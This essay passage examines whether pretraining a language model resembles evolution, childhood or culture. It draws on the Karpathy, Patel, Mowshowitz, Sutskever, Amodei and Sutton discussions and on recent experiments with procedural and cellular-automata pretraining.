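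Some dopamine signals may have little to do with reward. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* cites evidence that dopamine in one part of the brain signals the difference between the action an animal was predicted to take and the action it took. Such a signal could build habits through repetition alone.

In both main theories, animals learn from reward, but the theories disagree about the algorithm. If the backward-looking theory is right, Karpathy has some support, because searching for the likely causes of a reward is closer to his picture of people reviewing their work than to reinforcing everything that came before the reward.

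### Whether it extends to problem-solving

Karpathy accepts that people use RL for motor skills but doubts that they use it much for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, saying that he predicts other people's behaviour, and his own, better when he assumes that humans do use RL on intelligence tasks. He added that people are smarter about it than "pure RL", partly because they choose what to train themselves on.

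Neither of them offers much evidence. Mowshowitz gives no examples of his predictions, and another theory might make the same ones. Karpathy's evidence is that nobody makes hundreds of attempts at a problem and then reinforces every step of the few that worked. This is a fair objection to outcome-based RL as an account of how someone solves a single problem, but a weaker objection to it as an account of how people get better at solving problems over the years. By the law of effect, a student who often succeeds after drawing a diagram will probably draw more diagrams, whether or not she thinks about why.

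But a lot of problem-solving is planning, which works differently from habit. A driver who hears that a bridge has closed can change her route at once, because she has a model of the roads. A purely model-free learner would have to drive to the bridge and lose time before its estimates changed. Planning with a learned model still counts as RL in Sutton's sense, since the model is part of his standard agent. But when Patel brought up maths, Sutton said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is more like standard planning, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves.

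The experimental evidence comes from much simpler tasks, and it favours Karpathy more than Mowshowitz. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people who had learned from rewards which actions to choose. A combination of fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process explained their choices best, and neither is a standard RL algorithm.

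*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports something similar in people who repeatedly pressed one of four keys for between 1 and 100 points. In the juice example, the monkey's expectation moves halfway towards each new reward. In the model that AI found for these people, the value of the key they just pressed jumps all the way to the latest reward, as if they had remembered it. Only the values of the other keys change gradually.

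People in these experiments still used rewards to decide what to do next, so the results don't count against RL in Sutton's broad sense. They do suggest that standard RL algorithms describe even simple human choices less well than psychologists had assumed. But they are weak evidence about the kind of thinking Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagree over, because pressing keys for points is very unlike working on a hard maths problem, where it may take days to find out whether an idea was any good.

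## How far pretraining resembles evolution

Robots and animals both seem to need a useful starting point before trial and error begins. Karpathy's last two premises are that developers can't rerun evolution, and that imitating internet text gives a language model a usable starting point. Pretraining and evolution work very differently, but he compares them because each comes before an individual's own trial and error and improves its chance of earning a reward.

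| | Evolution | Learning in a lifetime | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genomes in a population | The connections in one brain | The weights of one network |
| What drives the change | Survival and reproduction | Rewards, surprises and other signals | Errors in predicting the next piece of text |
| What the next individual gets | A genome, from which it has to grow a brain | Nothing directly, so it has to learn again | An exact copy of the finished weights |

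The first two rows make pretraining look more like learning in a lifetime than like evolution, but the third sets it apart from both. A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much as the human genome, and no network has to grow from it the way a brain grows from a genome. The genomic bottleneck therefore doesn't apply, and pretraining can keep many details that a genome would have to leave out.

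The signals also differ in how much information they provide. An animal's whole life yields little more than a count of surviving offspring, whereas pretraining yields an error for every piece of text. Outcome-based RL is closer to evolution in this respect. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, estimates that it yields about one bit per attempt, and an attempt may be tens of thousands of pieces of text long.

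Karpathy rules out rerunning evolution because he doesn't know how to do it, but small versions are possible. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used a genetic algorithm to choose which networks reproduced, and trained each generation to sort items into broad and narrow categories. Offspring did not inherit the weights their parents had learned. The networks' errors stayed level or rose as they evolved, yet the evolved networks then learned the task about ten times faster. The journal's assessment called the study useful but its evidence incomplete, and sorting items is very different from running with a herd. The fourth premise therefore holds for anything on nature's scale, but researchers can still borrow evolution's method.

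The philosopher Daniel Grimmer wants engineers to borrow from evolution. He points out that standard training starts from a blank slate because engineers chose to start there, so its success never tested nativism, the view that much knowledge is innate. The success of neural networks therefore doesn't settle the debate in favor of empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience, though it can look that way.

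### Knowledge or a way of learning

Patel made the main objection to Karpathy's comparison in *AGI is still a decade away*. He argued that evolution gives us the algorithm for finding knowledge, not really the knowledge itself, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge. The networks that Midler and Vazquez evolved fit his description of evolution well, since they started out no better at the task but learned it faster.

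Karpathy agreed that Patel was right to push back, but said that pretraining does two separate things. It stores facts, and it builds small circuits that carry out procedures. The most important of these circuits allow in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from the text it is given without changing its weights. If the text pairs 1 with 5, 2 with 7 and 3 with 9, and then gives 4, a model can answer 11 even if it has never seen those pairs. Karpathy recalled research suggesting that networks do this by running, inside their layers, something like the error-correcting procedure that trained them.

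Patel tried to measure how much more information a model takes in from the text in front of it than from training. By his figures, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, or 0.07 bits of weights per piece. Its working record of the text in front of it grows by 320 kilobytes per piece, 35 million times as much. This overstates the difference in learning, because identifying one piece of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes can't be new information.

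Still, Karpathy's reply is good. Pretraining does produce a way of learning, but a limited one, because the model loses what it learned when the next conversation starts from the same weights. A foal that could learn only this way would have to learn again each day which zebra was its mother.

Mowshowitz disputed the other half of Patel's objection, arguing that evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, with remarkably few bits. The piglets' leg coordination and the kittens' stepping circuits support his argument. These are procedures rather than facts, but they are much more specific than a general learning algorithm.

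How much behaviour evolution builds in depends partly on how stable the environment is. Patel cited the writer Gwern, who thinks the ability to learn evolves only in a narrow range of cases, where something is worth learning but not so important that genes might as well build the exact circuit for it. Karpathy added that the environment has to be too unpredictable for evolution to build in the behaviour.

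Suppose an inherited behaviour gives an animal a benefit of 10 in the conditions it suits and 0 in any others. A learned behaviour gives a benefit of 7 everywhere, because learning takes time and involves mistakes. Inheriting the behaviour is better if the conditions hold in more than 70% of generations. For a foal, gravity and firm ground are present in practically every generation, but the mother's stripe pattern changes from one generation to the next.

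Much of what a person needs, such as a particular language or trade, has to be learned after birth, as a foal learns its mother's stripes. This is why a zebra inherits more of its finished behaviour than a human does. Walking is a poor example of this difference, because children and foals both start walking at about the age their brain size predicts.

### The cognitive core

Karpathy wants to keep the circuits and drop most of the facts. He calls the result a cognitive core, a model that can reason and solve problems and looks up information it doesn't have. He guessed that a billion weights might be enough, when leading models had about a trillion. Patel thought it could be even smaller.

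Karpathy's evidence that memorized facts hinder language models came partly from building nanochat, a simple chatbot he had just finished. He had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step, but the coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard one. He also thinks people benefit from their bad memories, which force them to look for general patterns. A language model, by contrast, can recite a random string after training on it once or twice.

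Mowshowitz had noticed the same kind of mistake but explained it differently. He thinks it is reasonable to expect the standard version of that routine, because almost nobody writes their own. The problem, in his view, is that the models keep making the mistake after someone corrects them. He predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong, because knowledge is integral to thinking. He wrote that a version of himself that was just as clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

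The nanochat example fits both explanations. Karpathy also conceded on the podcast that a model needs some basic knowledge, because one that looked up everything couldn't think in its head. The two of them still disagree about how much knowledge is enough and whether the rest does harm.

### Training without facts

Experiments with data that contains no facts test more directly whether the skills can come separately. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists, lists with the duplicates removed and sequences of balanced brackets. In one test, a tiny network had to find the value that went with a given marker among 30 pairs. It was right about 10% of the time without the initial training and 98% of the time after training on brackets. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled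 the symbols in the initial training data, which destroyed their structure.

The warm-up also helped larger networks learn from ordinary data. After 2.1 million pieces of abstract data, a model needed only 55% of the original web text to predict text equally well. The figure was 67% for code and, with a longer warm-up, 86% for maths. Jiang and colleagues still found gains in models with 1.3 billion weights.

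In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) warmed up language models on sequences of 12-by-12 grids. Each cell has one of ten states and changes according to its neighbours, under a rule set by a small random network. Every example has a different rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from earlier grids. This amounts to practice in in-context learning, with no facts to carry over between examples. The warm-up lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, by up to 6% in most of their comparisons, and helped more than a warm-up on ten times as much real text.

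These results look less promising for the cognitive core since *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the grid experiment. With the original settings, the warm-up gave a 5.4% improvement. When Stern and colleagues changed the scale of some of the random numbers the network starts from, the model without a warm-up improved enough to match the one with it.

Stern and colleagues also trained models with a fixed amount of computation, using a version of Karpathy's nanochat code. Models trained partly on abstract data never predicted text better than models trained only on text, even when there were only 100 million pieces of text and training had to repeat them. The models also lost what they had learned in the warm-up once training on text began. Mixing in abstract data throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly change how well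 the models predicted text.

The warm-up helped only when it was added to the full amount of text, and only in models that saw 50 or 100 million pieces of text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from. By a billion pieces, the advantage had gone. We should expect this of any prior, because a prior matters most to a learner with little experience of its own, such as a foal. It should matter much less to a language model that reads trillions of pieces of text.

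Stern and colleagues didn't test the lists that gave Jiang and colleagues their best results on text, so the abstract approach may still be useful. But every model in these comparisons later learned from ordinary text, code or maths, and none had its facts removed afterwards. The experiments therefore support Karpathy's claim that a model can learn some procedures without facts, but they provide little evidence about whether it could think well with few facts. They are better evidence for his fifth premise, since ordinary text was a hard starting point to beat.

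### Evolution, childhood or culture

In his comments on the Sutton interview, Patel noted that AI companies work in the opposite order to nature. Evolution produced an animal that learns from reward and can also imitate when that is useful. The companies first build a pure imitator, then hope that enough RL will turn it into a coherent agent with goals. If the order matters, a pretrained model may lack the learning from reward that came first in animals.

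Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, suggests that the missing part may be emotions. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, about a man whose brain damage had left him without emotions. The man could still talk fluently and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolution hard-coded emotions that let people judge whether things are going well long before the final result. He thinks pretraining could supply something similar, but he isn't certain.

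Sutskever doubts that pretraining has any human analogue. It is meant to stand in for both evolution and childhood, he said, but a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and understands what he knows more deeply. Evolution could explain why people learn quickly to see, hear and move. It could also help explain why teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, since they already have excellent vision. But it probably can't explain how people learn maths and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concludes that people may have a better learning algorithm.

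Even so, evolution is the obvious source of that algorithm. Sutskever's argument counts against inherited knowledge of maths, but it fits Patel's claim that evolution supplied a way of learning. The nearest equivalent for language models may be the work of developers, who try many network designs, training methods and reward functions and keep the ones that do well.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, places pretraining between evolution and human learning. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that models start from random weights, whereas a brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. A model therefore has to learn some of what evolution provides to a brain, as well as what a person learns through education. That would help explain why Llama 3 needed about 150,000 times as much text as the experiment by Stern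 and colleagues, which used 100 million pieces. Amodei places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

Patel asked why companies still build RL exercises to teach models particular office programs if models learn so well in context. Amodei answered that the aim is broad ability, not a list of skills. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalise well. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects RL to generalise better as its training broadens too. His scheme is reasonable, but it would be hard to prove wrong, because almost any amount of training falls somewhere between a childhood and billions of years.

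Culture may be a closer match than either. Patel described Quintin Pope's argument to Karpathy. Humans seem to have had brains like ours 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. In between, they had to build a culture that could pass knowledge from one generation to the next. A language model gets the results of that work from text, without repeating it. Culture explains what is in the 140 gigabytes better than evolution does, because most of it is knowledge that genomes never carried.

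Karpathy agreed only in part. He said models receive human culture but, as of October 2025, had none of their own. He saw no reason why one model shouldn't write a book for other models to read.

### Sutton's objection to starting from text

Sutton thinks text is the wrong starting point, whatever we compare it to. In Patel's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he argued that a prior must be about some truth. Patel suggested that a model does predict something that can turn out wrong, the next piece of text. Sutton replied that the next piece of text is what the model should say, so it is an action and not a prediction of how the world will respond.

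That is true when a model is talking to someone, but during pretraining the text already exists, and the model's guess about it is either right or wrong. Much of that text also describes what happened after someone acted. Patel later argued that it hardly matters whether we call the result a model of the world or of people, as long as it helps a system start learning from real outcomes. He pointed out that RL on pretrained models had produced gold-medal performances at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody knew how to achieve that with RL from scratch. In February 2026 Amodei said that scores on maths contests were still rising steadily each time the amount of RL training was multiplied, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on many other tasks.

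This strongly supports the fifth premise, at least where a program can check the answer. It gives weaker support to the view that only human text could have provided the starting point, because an undiscovered method might also work.

Sutton's other objection returns to the bitter lesson. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge needn't do any harm, but in practice it always has, because people get locked into that approach. He admitted that he was speculating about the psychology.

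Patel replies with Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. The supply is finite, but no civilisation could have got from water wheels to solar panels without burning fossil fuels along the way. Similarly, AlphaGo became superhuman after starting from human games, and AlphaZero later surpassed it without them, using much more computation. The same company built both, so starting from human games did not stop its researchers from moving to another method.

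But the change was easy to make in a closed game like Go, and companies that have spent billions on language models may find it harder. Patel accepts much of Sutton's longer-term view. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then build systems that learn much as Sutton describes.
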